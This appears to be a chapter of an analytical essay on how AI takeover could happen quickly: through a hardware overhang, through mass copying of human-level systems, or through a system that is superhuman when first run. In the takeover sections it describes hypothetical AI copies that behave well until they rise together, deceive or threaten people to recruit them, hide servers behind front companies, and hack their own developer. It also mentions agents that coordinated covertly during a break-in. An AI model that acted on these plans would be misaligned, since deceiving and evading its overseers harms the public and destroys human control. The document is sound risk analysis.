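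### Yudkowsky's resource bonanza

"Hard Takeoff", a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), describes a cruder way to get hardware. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or does paid work that is in almost unlimited demand and rents more machines. With the same design, it might now have ten thousand times as much computing power, which he guesses might make it improve only ten times as fast.

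A tenfold speed-up would turn fifty years into five, which is not sudden. Yudkowsky gets an abrupt takeoff by adding feedback. Each improvement now applies to ten thousand times as much hardware and so leads to more further improvements, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when more is added. In this example, the surplus hardware triggers recursive self-improvement rather than replacing it.

Yudkowsky also thought the program had to be reasonably good already. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running attempt to write common sense down as rules, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

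Another of his examples needs no feedback. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that a well-designed AI could think much faster than a person on a medium-sized cluster of computers, so finding the right design would cause a sudden jump in capability. Neural networks have achieved only a small part of this speedup. Current models write faster than people do, but nowhere near twenty million times as fast, because each word takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

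### Old computers and new chess programs

Chess gives an unusually clear measure of how far software can lag behind hardware. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tries to estimate how small a computer could have beaten him with a modern program.

One experiment simulated 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slower versions of itself and older programs. To imitate a slow machine, the number of positions Stockfish could examine was limited, and old benchmarks were used to match each limit to the processors of a particular year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, on a 486 desktop computer of a kind released in 1994. The resulting estimate of the overhang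 was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of a hundred to a thousand in computing power.

A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* redid the calculation using measurements of how fast Stockfish itself ran on old processors. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary computer from 1994 to 1997. Programs on ordinary computers actually reached his level around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years, whereas the old chart had implied closer to fifteen.

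With the right program, a home computer in 1997 could have played chess at a level that then took a supercomputer. This overhang never caused a jump, because programmers found the improvements gradually while computers also got faster. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version in fast games. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Chess players saw steady progress, though anyone can find an overhang in hindsight by comparing old programs with a better one.

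Even a very clever programmer in 1997 might not have been able to write Stockfish 8. According to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, some of the knowledge in modern chess programs, such as endgame tables and rules learned from huge numbers of games, came from large computers that nobody could have afforded at the time.

Extra hardware also helps less and less at chess. At the highest speed in the 2021 experiment, halving the number of positions Stockfish searched lowered its rating by 14 points. Near the lowest speed, one halving lowered it by 335. Nobody knows whether general intelligence follows the same curve. If it does, a thousand times more hardware might make a system that already had plenty only slightly more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was evidence against steeply diminishing returns, because our brains are only about three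 times the size expected for a primate of our build.

The author also found that a neural-network program handled slow machines worse than Stockfish did, and noted that some algorithms can't run at all on computers with too little memory. So old hardware adds to an overhang only if it can run the new method well.

### Whether developers leave hardware unused

Chess programmers in 1997 didn't know how to make good use of the computers they had, but today's AI companies know a way to turn more hardware into better AI, and they buy as much hardware as they can. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, one reader wrote that it would be surprising if a project reached human level without already using a lot of hardware, since hardware was cheap and helpful. Another replied that the ability to use hardware might arrive suddenly, but conceded that this jump would need an explanation.

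The recent figures mostly support the objection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and that this stock was growing about 2.2 times a year. The computing power used in the leading training runs was growing about five times a year. If both trends held, the largest run's share of the stock would more than double each year, and the room for a sudden scale-up would soon disappear. A commenter on an AI Impacts article estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 chips. By 2025, companies were building training systems with at least 100,000 newer chips.

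Idle chips also seem scarce. *What if we run out of capacity* collects remarks by executives, among them Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in February 2025 that the company was out of chips. A year later the head of Intel expected no relief until 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that he might have surplus chips, but that he couldn't run them because he had no finished buildings to plug them into. Epoch AI expects such delays to get worse, with each tenfold increase in scale adding about a year to construction time.

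Still, a chip shortage shows only that people have uses for the chips, and owners would move them to a much better use as soon as one appeared. The objection rests on the fact that the best training methods known already need about as much hardware as developers can get. Creating an overhang would require finding a method that needs far less.

Researchers keep making training more efficient, but they disagree about how fast. The researcher Tom Davidson contrasts OpenAI's estimate for image recognition with a faster one from Epoch AI. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, estimate even faster progress for language models.

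| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| OpenAI, image recognition (from Davidson) | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Epoch AI (from Davidson) | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Greenblatt and Mallen, language models | 3 to 4 times | 27 to 64 times |

Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because they cover different subjects and partly because they use different methods. OpenAI measured how much less computing it took to reach one fixed level of performance. Davidson thinks other estimates may be too high for anyone working with a fixed stock of hardware, because researchers may have found the easy improvements at each new scale as soon as bigger machines became available. This also counts against a large overhang, since some efficient methods may be impossible to find until the bigger machines exist.

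Steady progress doesn't create an overhang, even at the highest rate, because companies immediately use the savings to train bigger models. But the rates show how unusual a sudden hundredfold gain would be, since it would equal nearly nine years of progress at OpenAI's rate, or a little over three at the fastest rate in the table.

### A much more efficient method

There seems to be room for such a discovery. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could still improve by six to sixteen orders of magnitude, though the width of that range mainly reflects how little is known. A human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much as a small city. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like a brain, expects a method that needs very little computing power.

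Greenblatt and Mallen think that if AI that outdoes the best human experts arrives before 2040, there is about a 75% chance that a developer could build AI capable of takeover before AI labour had expanded chip production more than tenfold. In the comments, Greenblatt gives a roughly 50% chance that AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration of software research without extra hardware. If both estimates are right, there is at least a 25% chance that a developer could build takeover-capable AI without that acceleration. A hardware overhang is one way this could happen. Others include a one-off boost from AI researchers, weak competition, and an algorithmic advance like the reasoning models of 2024, which brought rapid gains because many easy improvements were still available.

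They use "overhang" for the case where existing chip factories could supply what a developer needed. When they wrote, AI accounted for about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. If AI chips took over the rest, their output could rise almost sevenfold without a new factory. AI's share has presumably grown since, so there is less production left to convert. Converting a production line also takes much longer than switching a data centre to a new program.

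The world has already used up one overhang of this sort. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to making AI chips. The AI boom therefore began with a large surplus of manufacturing capacity. Using up that surplus took years, investors and governments could see it happening, and chips are now in short supply.

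A sudden overhang would have to come from chips already installed in data centres. Suppose a company discovers a method that matches its best model using a hundredth of the training computation. It could train a model of the old quality in a day or so, then use the whole cluster for the usual few months to train one with a hundred times the effective computation. Nothing would look different from outside the company, because the number of chips, the electricity bill and the length of the training run would all be the same.

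### A pause in training

A long pause in training could also create an overhang if companies kept buying chips, as they probably would to serve customers with existing models. If a company's stock of chips grew 2.2 times a year, it would have about 1.2 times as much hardware after a three-month pause, 2.2 times as much after a year, and more than ten times as much after three years. Researchers might also find more efficient methods during the pause, if the rules let them test on small models.

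After a pause, capability might not jump to where it would have been without one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, companies jump back onto an underlying curve of progress when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays it by two years. The paper argues that the truth is probably somewhere between them, because a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size the year before, and paused companies would also lose revenue and research help from better models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that hardware is only one input, along with algorithms and supporting infrastructure.

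History offers little support for a rapid catch-up. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases in which a technology stopped advancing and then leapt ahead, and the summary published by AI Impacts gives the answer as "No." But as a commenter objected, most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not companies train new models.

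A leap would also require the pause to end suddenly. A government could raise the limit on training runs in small steps, which would release the surplus slowly, or restrict the supply of chips so that no surplus built up. In 2010, Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law for a similar reason, though he wondered who would want to.

Some people have argued that the danger of an overhang is a reason to build AI as fast as possible, so that the best systems always need most of the available hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on their book's website. They say that in 2023 Altman gave this excuse for rushing, and then rushed to build far more hardware. They also point out that the hardware a company used for training becomes available when training ends and can run large numbers of the finished AI.

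This last point is right, and it weakens the claim that rapid progress prevents every kind of surplus. The commenter who estimated that GPT-4 was trained on 10,000 chips thinks the model could run on about eight. The commenter also argues, less convincingly, that an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand such AIs run instead. But an AI that does that is improving AI, so this is an argument that self-improvement could create an overhang, and someone who doubts self-improvement can't rely on it.

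### How long the surplus would last

A hardware surplus for running an existing model could take effect within days, since people only need to load the model onto more machines. If the surplus is for training, the gains take as long to arrive as the training does. Suppose a method starts with a thousandfold surplus and the company trains three successive models, each with ten times the computation of the last. At two months each, it would use up the surplus in six months. After that, progress would slow to the rate at which the company could buy chips and improve its methods. Six months is little time for a government to respond, though it is much longer than the minutes or days in Bostrom's fast takeoff.

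In the standard account, self-improvement explains both how quickly an AI gains capability and how capable it becomes. A hardware overhang better explains the speed. It could also partly explain the level of capability reached, but how much depends on whether a larger model or more thinking time brings large gains, as Yudkowsky's comparison of brains suggests, or small ones, as in chess at high speed. An AI could get past this limit by finding more efficient methods, each of which would enlarge the hardware surplus again. That would be recursive self-improvement, and the overhang would only have helped it start faster.

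An overhang puts one project far ahead of the others only if that project has both the method and the chips. After a pause, every large company would have surplus hardware at the same time, and weaker companies might have used the pause to catch up. A single company with a secret method is more worrying, though rivals with similar amounts of hardware could scale up just as quickly once the idea leaked. A small group that found such a method might have no data centre, so it would have to rent machines, steal them or find a rich partner. Any of these could reveal what it was doing before it had made much use of the surplus.

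## Mass copying of human-level systems

As Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, the chips that trained a model can run it once training ends. The same chips can run a great many copies, because training takes far more computation than running a single copy. If each copy could do the work of a skilled person, the developer would gain a huge workforce in about the time it takes to load the model onto the machines.

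### Karnofsky's argument

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who had spent much of his career looking for cost-effective ways to help poor people, argued that such a workforce could defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he accepts that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous in the ways Bostrom described, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks the reader to suppose that, for some strange reason, people consistently build such systems so that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

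1. Training a human-level system takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it.
2. So whoever trains the first one can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number could reach billions.
4. A population of that size, with the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, could command resources comparable to humanity's.
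5. If it tried to overpower people, it could succeed.

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even though none of them could come here.

Step 3 reintroduces some self-improvement, because the copies look for ways to run more of themselves on the same chips. The population in step 2 is therefore a better starting point for testing whether a large number of copies can substitute for an intelligence explosion.

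Karnofsky expects some warning, because some AIs would misbehave early and get caught. But he points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. If AIs did the same, they would mostly behave well while companies made more copies of them. The takeover would be sudden because the copies changed their behaviour together, even if their abilities had stayed the same for years.

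### How many copies

The size of the population comes from a division:

copy-years = training computation ÷ (computation per second for one copy × 31.5 million seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and other biological quantities. He assumed that the first human-level system would appear around 2036, take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and use 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Running one copy for a year would then take about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations, so the computation used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

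Today's figures give about 20,000 times fewer copies than Karnofsky's example. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, running one copy for a year takes 3.15 × 10²² operations, so the computation that trained Grok 4 could run about 16,000 copies for a year. The smaller training run accounts for a factor of 2,000 of the difference, and the greater computation per copy accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

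The copying argument gets stronger the more computation it takes to train human-level AI. If someone trained a human-level system with only as much computation as Grok 4 took, people would have less time to prepare for it, but the training hardware could run only about as many copies as a large university has staff.

The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. Chips that performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months could perform four times as many in a year, so they could keep about 64,000 copies running. Each copy could also work more hours than a person, since it can run through the night.

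Training runs may never reach the 10³⁰ operations Karnofsky assumed. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach that size nearly five years after Grok 4. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects that power shortages will stop the growth at about 2 × 10²⁹. That much computation could run 63 million copies for a year on Karnofsky's estimate of what each copy needs, or about 6 million if each needs as much as a human brain.

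Developers can also make a model perform better by using more computation each time they run it, for example by letting it reason for longer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that developers can trade training computation against running computation over a range of about two orders of magnitude. If a company used that full range to reach human level with a hundredth of the training computation in Karnofsky's example, and each copy needed a hundred times as much computation to run, the 317 million copy-years would shrink to about 32,000. The first human-level AI may well arrive this way, because a company in a race has a reason to show that it can match a person before it can do so efficiently.

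### What a whole company could run

A developer's other chips could run the model too. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting, these could do about 10²⁵ useful operations a day. If each digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, that is enough for a little over 100,000 workers.

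Epoch AI's preferred estimate is that the output of OpenAI's models equals that of 7 million people, because this estimate is based on the computation that real models use. Epoch AI estimated that the models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour's worth of METR's software tasks, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

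In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues used nearly the same method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to estimate how many AI researchers one leading company could run. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. This gave 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide.

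| Hardware | Cost of running one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10³⁰ operations (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 317 million for a year |
| Grok 4's training run | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 16,000 for a year |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 10¹⁵ operations a second | just over 100,000 at once |
| The same chips (Epoch AI) | measured in tokens | 7 million at once |
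| OpenAI's chips, 2026 (Chan and colleagues) | measured in tokens | 20 million at once |

Most of the disagreement in the table is about how much computation it takes to run a copy. On some tasks, current models do a day's human work with about a sixtieth of the computation that a brain is thought to use in a day. One explanation is that AI is more efficient than a brain. Another is that these tasks happen to suit computers, as arithmetic does, and that the tasks at which AI still fails will take much more computation. Chan and colleagues state that their estimate of 20 million assumes expert-level systems will take about as much computation to run as today's. If that is wrong, the estimate could fall a long way by the time AI is good enough for it to matter.

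However, copies have been getting cheaper very fast. Forethought's researchers note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. They estimate that the price fell about tenfold a year. The stock of chips for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. At that pace, 16,000 copies become 250 million in three years. That is far too slow to be a sudden jump, but it suggests that Karnofsky's population could exist a few years after the first human-level system.

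### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei has popularized a similar picture among policymakers, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security advisor of a major state when 50 million such people appear somewhere in the world, acting ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to.

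The numbers are ambitious but not absurd. Fifty million copies running at ten times human speed would do the work of 500 million people, even if each copy worked only eight hours a day. That is about seventy times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in October 2025, a gap that would close in well under two years if capacity grew 25-fold a year.

Amodei's scenario is a less clean test of the power of numbers than Karnofsky's, because Amodei's copies are also much smarter and faster than people. His definition of powerful AI doesn't mention self-improvement, but he expects such AI within a few years partly because AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next model. He also rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, and he thinks people have good odds if they act carefully.

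### A century of research in a decade

The copies could change the balance of power by doing research, without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that this does not require AI progress to feed on itself.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" measures AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI's effort matches the human total, overall effort grows roughly as fast as AI's. In the paper's conservative case, the largest training runs have stopped growing by then, there is no software feedback loop, and growth in chips and efficiency is about 30% slower than in 2025. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes it about ten million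 times larger after a decade.

On their model, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. Their conservative case gives more than three hundred years of progress. They admit that this is too simple, because much research needs laboratories and experiments that take a fixed time. But they argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug trials lagged, and that where experiments do hold things up, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the best ones. To allow for the remaining obstacles, they suppose that a century of progress would take ten times as much additional effort, and their conservative case still easily exceeds that.

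The conservative case may still involve a feedback loop. It assumes that algorithms keep getting 2.5 times more efficient every year for ten years while AI does most of the world's research, so AI would often be finding those improvements. The case excludes accelerating improvement, so it avoids an intelligence explosion but not self-improvement in the inclusive sense.

Making progress ten times as fast would also not amount to a fast takeover. It would shorten five years of weapons development to six months, which is alarming, but the advantage would still take months or years to build up, and governments could see some of it happening. The researchers worry more that human decisions would not speed up. For example, leaders would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis if it had unfolded ten times as fast.

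### Why a million copies are not a million people

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,001 people vote on a question and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will almost certainly be right. If 1,001 equally accurate copies all give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Real copies vary from one run to the next, but they learned from the same material, so consulting more of them does little to make up for something they all failed to learn. Shared weaknesses matter more in a conflict than in office work, because a defender who finds a message that confuses one copy, or a pattern that identifies one, may have found something that works on all of them.

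A large population is also bad at keeping secrets. If each copy independently had one chance in 100,000 of revealing the plan each day, 16,000 copies would have about a 15% chance of exposing it on any given day, and seven million would expose it almost at once. But because the copies share their training, their lapses may not be independent. Perhaps nearly all of them would keep the secret, or nearly all would fail the same test. A developer who found one honest copy would then learn a lot about the others, an advantage that investigators of human conspiracies don't have.

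Copies also have to organise themselves. If one copy gets through 240,000 tokens in a working day, reading a 240-token update from each of 1,000 other copies would take the whole day. Large groups of copies would therefore need managers, summaries and divisions, and would have coordination problems like those of large companies. The limited evidence from 2026 is mostly about people directing AI. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is equivalent to about two and a half agents working around the clock, far fewer than millions. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, summarising a later OpenAI report, writes that a 40-fold rise in spending on computation produced only three times as many hours of work, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours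 still needed human help.

These figures are a good reason to doubt that a company could put a million copies to productive use next month. They are weaker evidence that copies couldn't coordinate a conspiracy, which no person would be supervising. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart coordinated over a makeshift message board. Karnofsky assumes coordination would be easy and says only that the AIs could, for example, open email accounts and write to one another. That explains how they could communicate, but not whether they would want the same thing. Salib argued that exact copies can still be rivals if each wants to do a task itself.

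### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Some work has to happen in order. In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how much this limits a machine that does many things at once, and the researcher Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the job as a whole goes only about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67%. If AI can speed up 95% of the work, the job can go at most twenty times as fast, however many copies the company runs.

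The limit depends on f, and Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows why it will differ between fields. In his model, the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. AI does a larger share of the tasks in software research than in cancer treatment, and the bottlenecks are weaker. Even in software research, there is a limit to how much adding researchers helps. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI argues that the usual models of AI research leave out how far people or machines can usefully divide the work. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested those models on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the models would hold for a workforce that multiplied suddenly. They also warn that even a very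 large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

A company could use the same chips to run a tenth as many copies, each thinking ten times as fast. The copies would finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, but a three-month training run would still take three months and bacteria would grow no faster.

Unlike research, though, some of the work of seizing power is easy to divide among many copies. Breaking into 50,000 poorly protected organisations is 50,000 separate jobs, and so is getting to know 50,000 officials. A human intelligence service has to choose its targets because it has few good officers. A population of copies could try them all, and would need only some of the attempts to work. Having many copies therefore helps most in preparing for a takeover, and less with the last steps, such as keeping an army from responding, where one failure could undo the rest.

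### Getting things done without bodies

The most obvious objection is that software can't arrest anyone or guard a building. Karnofsky replies that AIs could operate robots and military equipment remotely, and could recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising them good treatment afterwards. Amodei calls the lack of bodies the best counterargument to his own claim, but adds that AIs could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

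This last reply is strong, since a dictator also rules through people who obey him, mostly without having met him. But human helpers can change their minds. They also have families, talk to friends and sell stories to newspapers, so a plan that needs many of them is easier to discover. To do without them, an AI would need robots, which can't be copied as easily as software. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that even if robots became able to do most manual work overnight, factories would need time to build them. Forethought's researchers likened the general dexterity of the robots of 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

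The lack of bodies makes a takeover by copies slower, or limits it to what the copies can do through existing people and machines, but doesn't rule it out. This constraint also gets weaker every year that companies and armies put AI in charge of more equipment.

### Switching off the data centres

People could also turn the copies off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies, since most would run in a few places that people could shut down or attack. He thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and make plans. A human ally could rent it under their own name, so that it looked like an ordinary business to the authorities. Or the copies might break into their own company's systems and make it look as if they were busy earning money for the company. Once the headquarters had weapons and allies, governments might hesitate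 to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky says that a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. Whether this is true depends on how much computation each copy needs. Epoch AI's token-based estimate implies that one H100 could run about fifteen workers. At that rate, ten thousand workers would need about 700 chips, which a front company could rent without attracting much attention. A million would need about 70,000 chips and roughly 100 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide and even harder to defend. If each copy needs as much computation as a brain, even ten thousand would take about 40,000 chips. The hidden population would then be limited to thousands of copies at most, and would have to rely on skill rather than numbers to win.

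The copies left in the big data centres would still matter, because shutting them down would be disruptive. If hospitals, banks and air traffic control all relied on the same model, a government would hesitate to switch it off on suspicion alone. The copies might need only a few days' delay, though a government that had practised running those services without AI would have less reason to wait.

Keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger either. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few copies as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If governments allowed human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, a single escaped copy could break into or rent some of the others, earn money and multiply with little competition. This is another form of hardware overhang, in which the hardware goes unused because of a rule rather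 than a missing idea. A limit on copies would therefore also require some control over who can rent large numbers of chips.

### Finding work for the copies

A population of AIs can grow only if it can pay for more chips, steal them, or persuade someone to supply them. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could earn money through research and trading in financial markets. That would work for the first few thousand copies. Millions of traders with the same training would chase the same opportunities and compete away one another's profits, and the price of freelance programming would collapse if 20 million programmers offered their services in one week. Chips are also scarce, so the copies would have to outbid companies that already use them.

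Employers couldn't immediately absorb a huge new workforce either. If a shipping company with 3,000 staff suddenly got access to 300,000 first-rate analysts, somebody would have to decide what they should analyse, which contracts they may see and who is responsible when they are wrong. The company's ships would still take three weeks to cross the Pacific. The firm might get most of the benefit from the first few hundred analysts, and need a year of reorganisation to use the rest.

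This is a good argument against an overnight transformation of the economy, but a weaker one against takeover. Companies have already spent several years building their work around weaker models, and a human-level system could arrive as an upgrade to software that already has access to their systems. AI could also do much of the managing. And the copies wouldn't need to be useful to everybody, because a company could put all of them to work on AI research. Each leading developer now has a few thousand people doing that work, so even 100,000 capable additions would be an enormous change. If the gains compounded, this would start an intelligence explosion, so the quickest way to use the copies leads back to self-improvement.

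If the copies spread through the rest of the economy instead, the pace would depend on how fast organisations could hire, sign contracts and reorganise, and people would have years to set limits. If people set no limits, the copies would end up with the bodies, money and protected servers they lacked at the start. A takeover could then be as sudden as the one in the fictional country where the systems stopped obeying on a Friday night.

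## A system that is superhuman when first run

A large population of human-level copies would have to organise itself, keep its plans secret and find chips to run on. A single system far above human level might have to do much less of this, and people might build it without much help from AI. In this scenario, human researchers find a better way to train AI, use it in a full-sized training run, and get a system already far more capable than they are. Nobody uses a human-level AI along the way, so none has the chance to improve itself.

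The model passes through weaker stages during training, but a program that people wrote improves it, as with any other model, and the model does no research. It could become superhuman in a few weeks. This would count as recursive self-improvement only in the inclusive sense, and only if earlier AI helped write the program.

A system that is superhuman when first run can lead to a fast takeover only if one step of ordinary research produces a very large gain in capability. The model before it must be too weak to take over, and probably too weak to alarm anyone, while the new one must be strong enough to succeed. People who expect such a step usually cite a program that learned to play Go, the evolution of humans from apes, or the possibility that current AI lacks one crucial part.

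### Go in three days

DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and gave it only the rules of Go. The program started from random play and surpassed the best human players in three days. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet in which Yudkowsky noted that Go programs had improved impressively fast "without anything I'd remotely consider as seed AI being involved". Yudkowsky had coined "seed AI" in 1998, but by 2017 he preferred to ask how a system's power grows as it gets more resources and more optimization, with recursive self-improvement as only one part of the answer.

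Hanson's view of intelligence suggests that Go is a poor guide to other domains. If human power comes from an enormous stock of accumulated culture, as he holds, then a program can master a board game without acquiring most of what makes humans powerful. A program can also play millions of games of Go in a few days, but nobody can run a company or a military campaign a million times to find out which decisions were good.

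Even for Go, the three-day training time makes the climb look easier than it was. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) noted from the program's training curve that one version went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40, by which point it had used a little less than three times as much computation. But the final version was larger and seems to have needed more computation to reach each of those levels. The commenter estimates that a program of this type, properly sized at each stage, would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to become strongly superhuman as to become a skilled player.

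The commenter expects worse returns for general AI. Near the top of the human range, ten times as much computation might add only 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. The skilled player and the strongly superhuman one are 5.5 standard deviations apart on the commenter's scale, and closing a gap that size would then take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. At the recent fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, companies need about two years for a 30-fold increase, three and a half years for a 300-fold increase, and six and a half years for a 40,000-fold one. Better methods would shorten all of these times.

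DeepMind could take AlphaGo Zero through the whole human range of Go skill in days because Go needed so little hardware. A leading AI company already uses much of its hardware for its biggest training run. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a good precedent for a sudden jump only if the new method leaves a hardware overhang, meaning that it needs much less hardware than the company has.

### Apes, rats and humans

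In 2008 Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, yet only humans build cities. He thought this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, where one last change makes a mind far more powerful. Byrnes uses the same history more confidently. He says that not much evolution separates us from chimps, and that humans then invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain's design, even though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah.

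One reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, it favoured intelligence only indirectly and occasionally, through social competition. Intelligence rose quickly when evolution briefly favoured it. AI developers have aimed at intelligence all along, so they have no similar change of target to make.

Byrnes's observation that the brain stayed the same also counts against his argument. People with brains like ours lived for a very long time without farms, and science came thousands of years after the first farms. If the same brain could support both farming and science, something else must explain the delay, and the obvious candidate is that each generation had to learn from the last and add a little. A humanlike brain design alone would not make a newly trained AI superhuman. It would also have to learn what people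 already know, though it might do this in weeks by reading.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that evolution can only make small changes that each help the animal, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were useful separately. That would make an all-or-nothing secret unlikely. But researchers may not find these innovations in the order evolution did. Someone copying a steam engine part by part may see nothing move until the last part is in. Rat brains may also already contain every fundamental innovation. Larger brains still had to evolve a sufficient blood supply and protection from cancer, while a researcher with a working rat brain in software could enlarge it by changing one number and buying more chips.

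This last suggestion is speculative, but a jump could happen this way without any self-improvement. Few governments would be alarmed by a program only as intelligent as a rat.

### A missing part

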